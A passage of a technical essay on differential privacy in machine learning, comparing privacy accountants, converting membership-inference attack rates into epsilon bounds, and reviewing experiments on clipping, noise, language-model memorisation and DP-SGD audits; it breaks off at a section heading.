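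With little noise, the rule has the opposite effect. The five runs produce nearly the same model, so they flag nearly the same records, whether or not those records are members. In the revised version of their paper, Jayaraman and Evans compared two runs of this logistic regression with RDP at ε = 1,000, using the average training loss as the threshold. The second run flagged 95% of the members the first had flagged, and 94% of the non-members. They concluded that the overlap depends on properties of the data that are not strongly tied to membership, and dropped the tables of counts from that version.

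A model that leaked nothing could therefore "expose" about 500 members if its training were repeatable enough. The rise from 0 to 456 exposed members as RDP's budget grows to 100 may largely reflect more repeatable training. The counts are still useful for the regrouped table, because models with similar noise should be about equally repeatable and leak about equally. But they are poor evidence of how much more one model leaks than another, and the attack's advantage is a better measure of that.

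### One model, three certificates

Erlingsson and colleagues also reran part of the experiment, training logistic regression on Purchase-100. They reported the average true positive rate over the runs, which can be converted into a bound on ε. At a fixed ε, they found the same pattern as Jayaraman and Evans. With a target ε of 10, the model trained using naive composition had 3% of the non-private model's training accuracy and a true positive rate of 5.1%, while the model trained using RDP had 71% and 7.8%.

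They then listed the results by noise multiplier and computed the ε that each method certifies at δ = 0.00001. The true positive rates are again measured at a 5% false positive rate.

| σ | ε, naive | ε, advanced | ε, RDP | True positive rate | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 136.67 | 4.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 5.0% | 1.9% |
| 13.76 | 51.2 | 4.23 | 0.5 | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| 6.99 | 125 | 12.3 | 1 | 5.6% | 14% |
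| 1.06 | 8,421 | 37,722 | 10 | 7.8% | 71% |
| 0.44 | 44,770 | 3.5 × 10⁸ | 100 | 8.9% | 92% |

Each row describes one training setup, so the attack result must be the same for all three methods, and the table can only illustrate the argument. The regrouped table is a rough test of the argument because each cell comes from separately trained models.

The naive and advanced figures for σ = 1.06 are consistent with 5,000 training steps and a sampling rate of 2%. The classical Gaussian formula gives each step an ε of about 5.4. Sampling lowers this to ln(1 + 0.02·(e^5.4 − 1)), or about 1.7, and summing this over 5,000 steps gives roughly 8,400. Advanced composition adds the term kε(e^ε − 1), which alone is about 37,000.

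All three columns thus appear to take sampling into account, which makes this a fairer comparison of methods than the 2019 one, where only RDP did. The results also depend heavily on how the analyst counts releases. If each epoch counts as one release, naive composition gives an epsilon of about 540 for the same noise. Neither 540 nor 8,421 is a useful bound, since either would allow an attacker to be practically certain.

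Erlingsson and colleagues call the relaxed definitions "strict improvements". In their table, RDP is an improvement in every row, but advanced composition, which Jayaraman and Evans also counted as a relaxation, is not an improvement at low noise. Its certified ε is more than four times as large as naive composition's at σ = 1.06, and almost 8,000 times as large at σ = 0.44. An analyst can always report the smaller of the two.

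### From attack success to epsilon

An (ε, δ) guarantee limits an attacker's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) in two ways:

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ

The bounds on membership advantage, TPR − FPR, differ in how much of this they use. Yeom and colleagues proved theirs for pure differential privacy, where δ is 0. Subtracting FPR from both sides of the upper inequality gives an advantage of at most (e^ε − 1)·FPR, which is at most e^ε − 1 because FPR can't exceed 1. This last bound is loose because it takes FPR to be 1, and an attacker who flags every non-member has no advantage.

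Erlingsson and colleagues rearranged the same inequality to get FPR ≥ e^(−ε)·(TPR − δ). The advantage is then at most (1 − e^(−ε))·TPR + δe^(−ε), and setting TPR to its maximum of 1 gives

advantage ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) + δe^(−ε).

At ε = 1, this allows an attacker who catches every member while flagging only 37% of non-members. The lower inequality rules that attacker out, because under it anyone who catches every member must also flag almost every non-member.

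Humphries and colleagues used both inequalities. Adding them and collecting terms gives (1 − TPR + FPR)(1 + e^ε) ≥ 2(1 − δ), and therefore

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

An attacker reaches this limit when both inequalities hold with equality. At ε = 1, that means misclassifying 27% of members and 27% of non-members. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains that some mechanisms allow an attack with those error rates, but a particular training algorithm may not. The coin-flip survey with ε = 1 does allow one, so no formula that uses only ε and δ can give a tighter limit. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) expresses the same result as a limit on accuracy, which is 73% at ε = 1 for an attacker who initially considers membership 50% likely.

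| ε (δ = 0.00001) | e^ε − 1 (pure) | 1 − e^(−ε) + δe^(−ε) | (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.632 | 0.462 |
| 2 | 6.39 | 0.865 | 0.762 |
| 10 | 22,025 | 0.99995 | 0.9999 |

Any of these formulas can also be solved for the smallest ε that the model could satisfy, given an observed attack. Erlingsson and colleagues did this with their own bound. For the model with σ = 1.06, the attack's advantage is 0.078 − 0.05 = 0.028, and their formula gives an ε of at least 0.03 (they report 0.04). The tighter formula gives at least 0.06.

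Going through the advantage throws away most of the evidence, since a rise from 5% to 7.8% counts no more than one from 50% to 52.8%. Jayaraman and colleagues later bounded the advantage separately at each false positive rate. Here it is enough to put both rates into the upper inequality:

ε ≥ ln((0.078 − 0.00001)/0.05) ≈ 0.44.

This is more than ten times the bound in the note, and it needs no new mathematics. The inequality is the note's own starting point for its proof. The same step changes the other rows:

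| σ | Lower bound in the note | Lower bound from the two rates | Upper bound from RDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.76 | 0.003 | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| 6.99 | 0.006 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 1.06 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 10 |
| 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 100 |

At σ = 1.06 the gap between proof and attack shrinks from a factor of 250 to a factor of 23.

These lower bounds are estimates from a finite sample. If the rerun tested 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, as the original experiment did, the 95% lower limits are about 0.35 for the 0.44 bound and about 0.01 for the 0.11 bound. Even these limits assume that the records are independent, although all the records in a run share one model. For what appears to be the same setup at σ = 0.44, the note gives a true positive rate of 8.1% in one place and 8.9% in another, which would imply bounds of 0.48 and 0.58.

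The conversion also assumes that members and non-members come from the same distribution. Humphries and colleagues broke this assumption by sorting records from the 1994 US census into two clusters, training a private network on records from one and using records from the other as non-members. Standard attacks did much better than on randomly mixed records, and they performed "alarmingly well" at ε of 1 and above. In the theoretical extreme, where all n training records are copies of one another, the guarantee about a single record weakens from ε to nε. Differential privacy only limits the effect of one record, so these results don't contradict it, but someone who converted them into a lower bound on ε could wrongly conclude that the guarantee was false.

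### What to hold fixed

Both research groups expect the same results in every experiment described so far. Erlingsson and colleagues write that if developers train to a fixed ε under different definitions, the actual privacy loss "will vary wildly", and that the simplest definitions should show the least attack success and the least utility. Jayaraman and Evans had come to the same view in their August revision, where they thank three of the note's four authors for helping to validate and improve the work. The two groups still disagree about the comparison that matters when a better privacy accountant becomes available.

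The case for comparing at a fixed ε is strongest when that ε is too large to protect anyone by itself. Suppose the statistics office has a policy of ε = 10 at δ = 0.00001 for its 100 counts. Naive composition requires a σ of 57, which limits any attacker's advantage to 0.07. A lossless accountant requires a σ of only 5, which allows an advantage of 0.68. An attacker who tolerates a 1% false positive rate can then identify 37% of members, up from 1.6% under naive composition. The excess noise was protecting the people in the data, and the new accountant removes it without any change to the policy. Jayaraman and Evans similarly argue that the value of these mechanisms lies in their effect on realistic attackers, since the formal guarantees mean little at such budgets.

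Defenders of the fixed-noise comparison can answer that nobody chose that excess noise, which depends on how many results the office happens to publish. At ε = 1, the classical formula limits the advantage against a single count to 0.08, while naive composition over 100 counts limits it to 0.007, so two groups with the same certificate get very different protection. If the office wants the protection of σ = 57, it can use an exact accountant and set the target at ε = 0.63, and the public would then know how much protection it was getting. Avoiding good accountants to keep the noise high would hide the size of that protection, and the next developer to update the software would remove it without noticing.

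A developer may instead start from the accuracy a product needs. If the training settings stay the same, that accuracy determines the noise, so a better accountant changes only the reported ε. Read this way, the rows of the regrouped table support Erlingsson and colleagues, because leakage stays about the same while ε falls a hundredfold. They also support the original claim that privacy is never free, in the sense that no choice of accountant makes a model of a given accuracy harder to attack.

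There is evidence for more than one of these habits. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (2024) describes the standard practice as setting the noise to meet a target ε, often between 2 and 10, and Kaissis and colleagues also report that calibrating to a single ε and δ is common. The 2019 warning applies directly to that practice. But Jayaraman and Evans themselves observed that developers often choose whatever ε gives acceptable utility, which is closer to holding utility fixed. Their survey of models trained with relaxed definitions includes round budgets such as 2, 4 and 8, which look like targets, and others such as 3.84 and 6.11, which look like a privacy accountant's output for noise chosen beforehand.

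A comparison at fixed ε must also fix δ. Terada and colleagues point out that a publisher can obtain a smaller ε for the same guarantee by choosing a larger δ. The office's counts with σ = 5 satisfy ε = 10 at δ = 0.00001 but about ε = 7.6 at δ = 0.001. According to *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025), δ has no standard value and the choice normally depends on the dataset, so published values of ε are seldom directly comparable.

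Some researchers therefore want developers to set a fixed level of risk. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) converts pure-privacy budgets into values of μ that allow a worst-case attacker the same success. For example, pure differential privacy with ε = 1 limits an attacker with a 1% false positive rate to identifying 2.7% of members, and a Gaussian release with the same limit has a μ of about 0.40. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* proposes choosing the noise directly from a limit on attack success, because setting ε and δ first adds more noise than the limit requires.

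To cap the advantage at 0.1 for its counts by way of ε, the office would use the tight formula to set ε at 0.20, and an exact accountant would then require a σ of about 163. A direct calculation from the trade-off curve shows that a σ of 40 is enough. Switching to the direct method would again cut the noise and make attacks easier, raising the best possible advantage from 0.025 to the full 0.1. For these counts, however, no later accountant could reduce the noise further without breaking the promised limit.

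## Experiments that vary the noise or the training settings

The 2019 experiment held the training settings fixed and used each accounting method to calculate the noise. Other researchers have since set the noise directly, or held ε fixed and varied the settings. When the settings are fixed, leakage falls as the noise grows, and most of the drop occurs at noise levels too low to give a useful privacy guarantee. When ε is fixed, a language model may reproduce most of the secrets in its training data or hardly any, depending on the settings, and models trained with a larger noise multiplier often reproduce more.

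### Clipping without noise

DP-SGD clips each gradient to length C and adds noise with standard deviation σC. The certified ε depends on σ but not on C. If σ is 0, no finite ε holds, however tight the clipping.

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Nicholas Carlini and five colleagues tested both parts against a much stronger attack than those of 2019. The loss-threshold attack applies the same threshold to every record, so it tends to mistake easy records for members. Their likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) judges each record separately. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them on data that includes the record, and fits one bell curve to the confidence scores from each half. The attacker then guesses whether the record is a member based on which curve better matches the target model's score. On a CIFAR-10 model with no protection, LiRA identified 8.4% of members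 at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the loss-threshold attack identified none.

Clipping alone weakened LiRA considerably, and the small amounts of noise that reduced it to chance at looser thresholds left the certified ε very large. The models had these accuracies:

| Noise multiplier σ | C = 10 | C = 5 | C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.0% | 78.5% | 61.3% |
| 0.2 | 73.9% | 77.1% | 62.8% |
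| 0.8 | 36.9% | 43.3% | 61.3% |

The same σ adds ten times as much noise at C = 10 as at C = 1, but ε is the same. At C = 1, clipping alone lowers the model's accuracy so much that the noise does not lower it further.

Zitao Chen and Karthik Pattabiraman ran a similar test in *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing*, as a baseline for a defence of their own called HAMP. Their results for the Purchase-100 shopping data show how much clipping contributes:

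| Training | Certified ε | True positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping, no noise | none | 14.37% | 0 |
| C = 10, no noise | none | 3.86% | under 1% |
| C = 1, no noise | none | 0.67% | 8.2% |
| σ = 0.5 (apparently also with C = 1) | 62.5 | 0.50% | 13.6% |

Nearly all of the drop occurs before any noise is added. Chen and Pattabiraman also report 0.36% at ε = 4, but that figure is an average over several datasets, so it does not belong in this series.

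Clipping probably works so well here because the most exposed records tend to be unusual ones with large gradients. A mislabelled photograph whose gradient is 50 times the clipping threshold would affect the model update 50 times as much without clipping as with it.

Its protection is uneven, though. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four small language models without protection, with clipping only, and with full DP-SGD at ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001. They planted email addresses and phone numbers in the training data, repeating each between 1 and 50 times. Then they prompted the model with the text preceding a secret and counted how often the secret appeared in the answer.

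| Model | Copies of each secret | No protection | Clipping only | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 88.1% | 40.8% | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20 | 94.7% | 38.7% | 0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 61.7% | 83.3% | 0 |
| VaultGemma-1B | 50 | 45.8% | about 45% | 0 |

Clipping delayed leakage in two models, had almost no effect on VaultGemma and made leakage worse in Gemma-3. Without noise, even Llama leaked every secret that was repeated 50 times. With noise, Noor and colleagues recovered none of the secrets in 9,600 attempts. The formal privacy guarantee does not explain that result, because it counts 50 copies of a phone number as 50 records, and adding up the ε for each copy gives ε = 250 for the number itself.

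The private models recited nothing partly because they learned less of everything. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama's accuracy fell from 81% with clipping to 47% with noise, and VaultGemma's fell from 64% to 32%, about the same as guessing among three answers. However, Gemma-2 still scored 74% with noise and also recited nothing. These results may not hold for larger models. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), private fine-tuning protected a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters better than the other methods compared, but it prevented memorisation less well as the models grew to 8 billion.

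### Leakage that falls before the certificate means anything

*Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (Brännvall, 2026) isolated the effect of noise more cleanly and used stronger attacks. For each of four datasets and four noise levels, the attacker trained 64 shadow models with the target's DP-SGD settings, so the attack could adapt to the noise. The clipping threshold stayed at 10, and δ was about one over the number of training records. Each cell gives the true positive rate of the best of four attacks at a 1% false positive rate, followed by the model's accuracy.

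| σ | Certified ε | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Location data | Purchase-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 15.6% / 76% | 9.3% / 40% | 15.3% / 66% | 2.1% / 90% |
| 0.01 | over 100,000 | 4.9% / 72% | 2.8% / 28% | 8.4% / 65% | 1.7% / 87% |
| 0.1 | over 1,000 | 3.8% / 71% | 2.4% / 26% | 3.6% / 56% | 1.6% / 86% |
| 1.0 | 5.7 to 8.9 | 1.3% / 54% | 1.2% / 9% | 1.5% / 7% | 1.2% / 77% |

Leakage falls with every increase in noise on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, a σ of 0.01 removes more than two-thirds of the leakage and lowers accuracy by less than five points, though the certified ε is above a million. The labels leave unclear whether the noiseless baseline was also unclipped; if it was, clipping caused part of that first drop in leakage. Only the last step, to a σ of 1, gives a single-digit ε, but it ruins two of the four models.

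Measured leakage does not track ε because ε is extremely sensitive to σ when there is little noise. In Chen and Pattabiraman's runs, raising σ ninefold, from 0.1 to 0.9, lowered ε by a factor of about 1,100, from 12,069 to 10.9. Both values of ε are too large to rule out much leakage.

An attack can also do no worse than chance, and near chance a finite test can't distinguish one noise level from the next. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 members with a threshold that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members. Blind guessing would flag about 10 members, give or take 3, so the test couldn't reliably distinguish a true rate of 0.13% from 0.10%.

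Several recent experiments seem to have reached that floor. In *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (2025), eight attacks on an image classifier each identified at most 0.16% of members at σ = 0.2 and at most 0.13% at σ = 0.5, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Some attacks scored slightly better against the noisier model, presumably by chance. In *DIME* (2026), five attacks on image generators trained on 1,000 photographs of faces did about as well as guessing, whether ε was 1, 4 or 10 (δ = 0.00001). Noor and colleagues likewise found hardly any difference between ε = 3, 5 and 8.

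Experiments like these cannot settle whether a better accountant reduces people's privacy. In the 2019 setup, going from ε = 1 to ε = 10 under RDP cut σ about sevenfold, while replacing RDP with Gaussian differential privacy at ε = 1 would cut it by only about a quarter. An attack that shows no difference after the larger cut will not detect the effect of the smaller one. *DIME* concludes that DP-SGD is a "complete defense" against membership inference on diffusion models, but five attacks on 1,000 photographs cannot establish that.

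### Near chance for which attack, and for whom

A score near chance may only mean that the attack performs poorly under noise. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) gives that explanation for LiRA's collapse under DP-SGD, and Brännvall's results support it. LiRA estimates a separate average and spread for the models trained with each record and for those trained without it. When noise makes the difference between them small, errors in those estimates obscure it. A simpler attack, BASE, pools all the shadow models. Measured by how often a random member scores above a random non-member, BASE beat LiRA and its two refinements on only one of the four datasets without noise, but on all four at σ = 1. On CIFAR-10 at that noise level, BASE ranked the member higher 52.6% of the time, compared with 50.9% for LiRA and 50% for guessing. An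 evaluator who ran only LiRA would therefore have measured about a third of the advantage over chance that BASE found.

The floor also depends on the data. *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes an attack on a model that predicts electricity use. With DP-SGD at σ = 1 and C = 10, the attack still identified 3.26% of the training records at a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 33 times the rate expected from guessing. Without DP-SGD, it identified more than twice as many. The rule of thumb that a little noise defeats membership inference comes largely from experiments on image classifiers.

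Averaging attack results over a dataset can also hide a privacy failure that affects one person. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes a hypothetical mechanism that reveals whether one particular person is in the data and protects everyone else perfectly. On a dataset of 50,000 records, no attack's true positive rate could exceed its false positive rate by more than 0.002 percentage points, so the mechanism would pass every test described so far.

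They therefore measured leakage on canaries, which were 500 images chosen to resemble the most vulnerable records, such as mislabelled photographs. Five defences without formal guarantees, including HAMP, leaked between 2 and more than 50 times as much on canaries as on ordinary images. HAMP also blurs the model's confidence scores, which weakened the LiRA attack. An attack that used only the predicted labels for 18 shifted and mirrored copies of each image found almost three times as much leakage as LiRA.

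DP-SGD leaked less in this test than its certified ε would suggest. Aerni and colleagues tuned one model to at least 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a certified ε above 3,000, and another to 91%, with an ε above 100 million (δ = 0.00001). HAMP leaked about ten times as much on its canaries as the 88% model, at slightly lower accuracy. Weak noise therefore protects unusual records too, at least from an attacker who sees only the finished model. But when they tuned DP-SGD to around 92% accuracy, it no longer gave reasonable protection even against that attacker.

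Measured leakage can also fall with no change in the noise or ε. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, added a filter that drops outlying records during training. The filter scores each record using only that record and the privately trained model, so two datasets that differ in one record still differ in at most one after filtering, and the original privacy proof still holds. Audits that plant unusual images then measured an ε close to zero, and the model lost little accuracy. Modi and colleagues warn against treating this as proof of safety. Either the filter lowers the privacy loss or existing audits miss some of it, and their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

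### The same epsilon with different settings

In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fixed ε and δ, varied the training settings, and used a privacy accountant to calculate the noise that each combination of settings needed.

They fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-2 on about 33,000 emails from the energy company Enron, and two sizes of Llama-2 on TOFU, a dataset of invented authors. The secrets were details such as phone numbers in the emails and each author's genre in TOFU. They used five values of ε from 1 to 16, with δ slightly below one over the number of records. For each ε, they tried up to 60 combinations of batch size, number of steps and learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. They discarded models that improved less than 90% as much as the best one during fine-tuning, so that a model would not appear private merely because it had learned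 nothing.

Three scores measured memorisation:

- The compression ratio divides the length of a secret by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it.
- The verbatim ratio is the share of secrets that the model completes correctly from their opening words.
- The attribute ratio is the share of authors whose genre appears in the answer when someone asks for it.

Hu and colleagues used paraphrases to enlarge the TOFU dataset fourfold. On this version, at ε = 8, some Llama-2-7b models gave the right genre for more than 80% of the authors in the dataset, while others did so for very few. The spread grew with model size, dataset size and ε. Changing the random seed made far less difference than changing the settings.

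To see which settings mattered, they fitted a linear regression of the memorisation score on the logarithm of each one:

| Setting | GPT-2 small on Enron, ε = 4 (compression ratio) | Llama-2-7b on TOFU, ε = 16 (attribute ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.13 | 0.029 |
| Number of steps | 0.37 | 0.048 |
| Learning rate | 0.51 | 0.068 |

All six coefficients are positive and highly significant. With natural logarithms, doubling the learning rate raises the share of genres that Llama reveals by 4.7 percentage points, doubling the number of steps raises it by 3.3 points, and doubling the batch size raises it by 2.0 points. Hu and colleagues treat the regression as exploratory because the true relationship may not be linear.

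All three changes are also standard advice for training an accurate private model. A developer who follows that advice keeps the formal privacy guarantee and gets better text, but the model also memorises more. Hu and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch result.

### Why a larger noise multiplier can go with more memorisation

At a fixed ε, larger batches and more steps both require a larger σ, because training uses each record more often. Memorisation still increased, as leakage did at higher sampling rates in Kaissis et al. and Hayes et al.

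With a batch size of b, the noise in each averaged update has a standard deviation of σC/b. A bigger σ with a bigger batch may leave the update no noisier than before. Some arithmetic shows what happens over a whole run. Suppose a record's clipped gradient always has length C and points the same way. With n records, T steps and a learning rate of η, the record takes part in about bT/n steps and moves the model by C/b times η in each, so its total push is

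η · T · C / n.

The noise in that direction accumulates to η√T·σC/b. When σ is well above 1, the guarantee depends on the settings almost entirely through the sampling rate times √T, divided by σ. *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference* (2024) derives a limit on membership inference of this form, and the learning rate does not appear in it. Calling that ratio μ, as for Gaussian releases, the total noise becomes

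η · T · C / (μ · n).

A record shifts the model's parameters by μ times the noise, whatever the training settings. At ε = 4 and δ = 0.00001, μ is about 0.93. Doubling the steps or the learning rate doubles both the shift and the noise, and the batch size cancels out. The doubling doesn't help an attacker who sees the noisy gradients, but it may greatly help one who types prompts, because a model whose parameters have barely changed in training can't reproduce a phone number, even if an expert could clearly detect the record's effect on those parameters.

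This sketch fits the regression's ordering, in which batch size matters least, but it leaves out a good deal. Some of the runs used the Adam optimiser, which rescales the gradients. When σ is small, it needs to grow more slowly than the batch size, so large batches get less noise per update, which may be why the batch-size coefficient is above zero. If k records contain the same secret, their combined contribution to the update is k times as large as one record's, while the noise stays the same.

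If the developer instead has a fixed computing budget, doubling the batch means halving the steps. In the sketch, σ then rises by about 41%, and in the regression, GPT-2's compression ratio falls by 0.17, so more noise does go with less memorisation in this case. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) also finds that, when the number of passes through the data is fixed, the noise per step is a poor guide to the best batch size. The noise accumulated over the whole run was a better guide, provided the run had enough steps.

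The learning rate is the most informative of the three settings because changing it doesn't change the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate or the number of steps. Two runs that differ only in learning rate therefore have the same ε at every δ and the same worst-case trade-off curve, but they memorise different amounts. Audits, which estimate ε from planted records, can miss this difference entirely. In *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025), the auditor knows the training parameters, so neither the learning rate nor the clipping threshold affects the result. In *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), three auditing methods gave much the same estimates across a range of learning rates at a claimed ε of 8, but smaller batches made the audit harder because the planted records contributed less often.

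### Two explanations

Hu and colleagues suggest that the models may have different real values of ε below the same certified upper bound. The certificate assumes an attacker who sees every training step, but the researchers prompt only the finished model, and later steps can partly hide the traces of earlier ones.

To check this, they audited the models by comparing losses on planted records that were in the training data with losses on planted records that were not. The audited ε varied with the settings, as the explanation requires, but its rank correlation with memorisation was −0.13 rather than strongly positive. They measured utility by loss on new text, where lower is better. The audited ε had a correlation of −0.71 with this loss, so models with a higher audited ε tended to have better utility, while memorisation had almost no correlation with it (−0.05). The audited ε therefore presumably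 reflected how well each model had learned in general.

This counts against using such audits to predict memorisation, but doesn't refute the explanation, because an audit gives only a lower bound, which could rank the models wrongly if it is loose. Noor and colleagues found a similar mismatch for individual secrets. Among records that were all in the training data, a membership attack called WBC ranked a secret the model would recite above one it wouldn't 54% of the time, barely better than chance. A score based on the loss did so 69% of the time. Detecting a record's influence on the model therefore helps somewhat, but not much, in predicting whether the model will recite it.

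Their other explanation is that the privacy profiles differ. Hu and colleagues computed the profiles of three runs with 150, 500 and 2,000 steps, all with ε = 4 at δ = 0.000001. The curves cross at that point. At larger δ the longest run has the highest ε, and at smaller δ it has the lowest. Such differences could well contribute to the effects of batch size and number of steps. They can't explain the effect of the learning rate, which is the largest of the three, because the profile doesn't depend on the learning rate.

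### Whether differential privacy limits memorisation at all

Hu and colleagues largely accept that these results are not a failure of differential privacy, which limits what one record can change but does not cover what a model may recite. To check whether averaging over secrets explained the results, they also scored each model by its worst secret, and found the same patterns. They conclude that what the guarantee covers differs from what they measured.

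The objection is too strong as stated, because limiting how much one record can change a model's output also limits how likely the model is to recite that record. Suppose a random seven-digit phone number appears in one record. A model trained without that record would produce the number with a probability of one in ten million. At ε = 8, training on the record can raise this to at most about 0.03%, plus δ. At ε = 16 the limit is about 89%, which gives very little protection. The limit is also weaker for facts that are easier to guess, such as an author's genre. If a model trained without the record would guess the genre correctly 10% of the time, ε = 8 sets almost no limit.

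*A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) calculates limits on an attacker's advantage in extracting realistic secrets. At ε = 1, the advantage is far below 0.05 for a typical numerical password, but the limit for the most popular password is 0.24. Attempts to reconstruct 100 planted secrets from a privately trained GPT-2 stayed below these limits, probably because the attacker saw only the final model.

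Repeating a fact across records weakens the guarantee further. In the enlarged TOFU, each fact appears in about four versions, so if each record has an ε of 8, simple addition gives the fact an ε of about 32. A phone number in an email signature probably occurs in many of the sender's messages. The 80% of genres that the model revealed is therefore consistent with its guarantee, which covered only single training examples. The secrets appeared in more than one example and were not hard to guess.

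The variation still matters to anyone who uses ε to compare models. Hu and colleagues consider a regulator who tests a model with ε = 8, finds that it does not reproduce secrets from its training data, and approves every model with an ε of 8 or less. A model with an ε of 4 would pass under that rule, but it could reproduce more secrets than the tested model if its developer trained it for longer or at a higher learning rate.

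## Audits with worst-case attackers

In most of these experiments, the attackers had a finished model, tested records that happened to be in the data, and did far worse than the certified ε allows. An audit gives the attacker as much of the power assumed in the proof as possible, then measures how close the attack comes to the certified ε. If even this attack falls far short, the accountant may be overestimating the privacy loss, and a better one could allow unnecessary noise to be removed. An attack that comes close shows that there is no such noise to remove.

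### From counts to a lower bound

Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, run an audit as a game between an attacker and a trainer. The attacker picks a dataset and one extra record, the canary. The trainer secretly decides whether to include the canary, trains a model with DP-SGD and hands over the result. The attacker then guesses whether the canary was included. Each round gives only one right or wrong guess, so they repeated most of their experiments 1,000 times.

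In the simplest version, the canary was an ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph and the attacker could only query the finished model, which had a certified ε of 4 at δ = 0.00001. The attack had a true positive rate of 0.017 and a false positive rate of 0.002. With 1,000 models on each side, that means these counts:

| | Canary in the data | Canary left out |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attacker says "present" | 17 | 2 |
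| Observed rate | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| 95% interval for the true rate | 1.0% to 2.7% | 0.02% to 0.7% |

The observed rates differ by a factor of 8.5, which would imply an ε of at least 2.1. But two false alarms are thin evidence. The intervals in the last row come from the Clopper-Pearson method, which finds every true rate that is reasonably compatible with a count. The auditor takes the least favourable end of each interval and puts both into the error-rate inequality:

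ε ≥ ln((0.0099 − 0.00001)/0.0072) ≈ 0.32.

Nasr and colleagues report 0.31. (The auditor also tries the mirror-image inequality, which uses missed canaries instead of false alarms, and keeps the larger result.)

A result that looks strong can disappear after correcting for sampling error. Modi and colleagues calculate that 11 correct detections against one false alarm suggest an ε of 2.4, but the lower bound corrected for sampling error is zero. Training more models doesn't help if the counts stay that low. The number of trials also limits how large an ε an audit can prove. An attacker who guesses right in all 1,000 trials proves only that ε is at least 5.6, so an audit of that size could never confirm a certified ε of 8. Ten times as many models would raise the limit to about 7.9.

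### What the attacker may see and change

The privacy proof for DP-SGD covers an attacker who sees the noisy gradient at every step, sets the canary's gradient and chooses all the other data. Nasr and colleagues audited DP-SGD with attackers who had progressively more of these powers.

| What the attacker controls and sees | Data | Certified ε | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary record, queries to the final model | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.31 |
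| A specially made record, every intermediate model | Purchase | 2 | 0.25 |
| A new record at every step, every intermediate model | Purchase | 2 | 0.37 |
| The canary's gradient and the whole dataset, every intermediate model | Built by the attacker | 4 | 3.6 |

To make a record stand out, the attacker trains shadow models and adjusts the record until they perform poorly on it. This attack worked only slightly better when the attacker could see the intermediate models than when it could see only the final one. Letting the attacker choose the gradient helped more. In that version, the attacker finds the parameters that training changes least, pushes them alternately up and down with the largest gradient that clipping allows, and later looks for that pattern in the weights.

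In the last row, the attacker also labels every other record with the model's own predictions, which makes the ordinary gradients zero, and sets the learning rate to zero to keep them there. The updates then contain only noise and the canary. The privacy guarantee has to hold even for a model like this, which nobody would train in practice.

In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) tested whether the proof is tight only for such absurd datasets. Measured leakage matched the certified ε on natural datasets too, provided the attacker could see every update. An earlier group had concluded that leakage depends on the dataset, which Nasr, Hayes and colleagues attribute to the use of attacks weaker than the definition permits.

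Their audit also needed only two training runs, because it used the known shape of the noise. Suppose an attacker misses the canary in 16 of 100 models and raises 16 false alarms in another 100. The ratio of 84 to 16 implies an ε of at least 1.7. But if the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, the 16% error rates put their centres two standard deviations apart. This corresponds to Gaussian differential privacy with μ = 2, or an ε of 10 at δ = 0.00001. After correction for sampling error, the two estimates fall to about 1.1 and 6.3. Nearly all of the difference between them comes from the assumption about the curves.

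Attackers can see every update in federated learning, where many devices train one model together by exchanging updates. A dishonest participant can submit a made-up gradient and watch the model change. A company that trains on its own servers can prevent this because it computes the gradients itself and need not publish intermediate models. An attacker can then at most plant a record in the training data and study the final model.

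Audits of this weaker position have improved. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) audited full training runs with 200 models each, half of them trained on the canary. They chose the worst possible starting parameters, which is fair because the proof holds for any starting point. In 2025, Tudor Cebere, Aurélien Bellet and Nicolas Papernot audited the final model alone and let the attacker choose the canary's gradient. Modi and colleagues class both results as nearly tight, meaning that the bounds are within about 30% of the certificate.

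### Auditing with a single run

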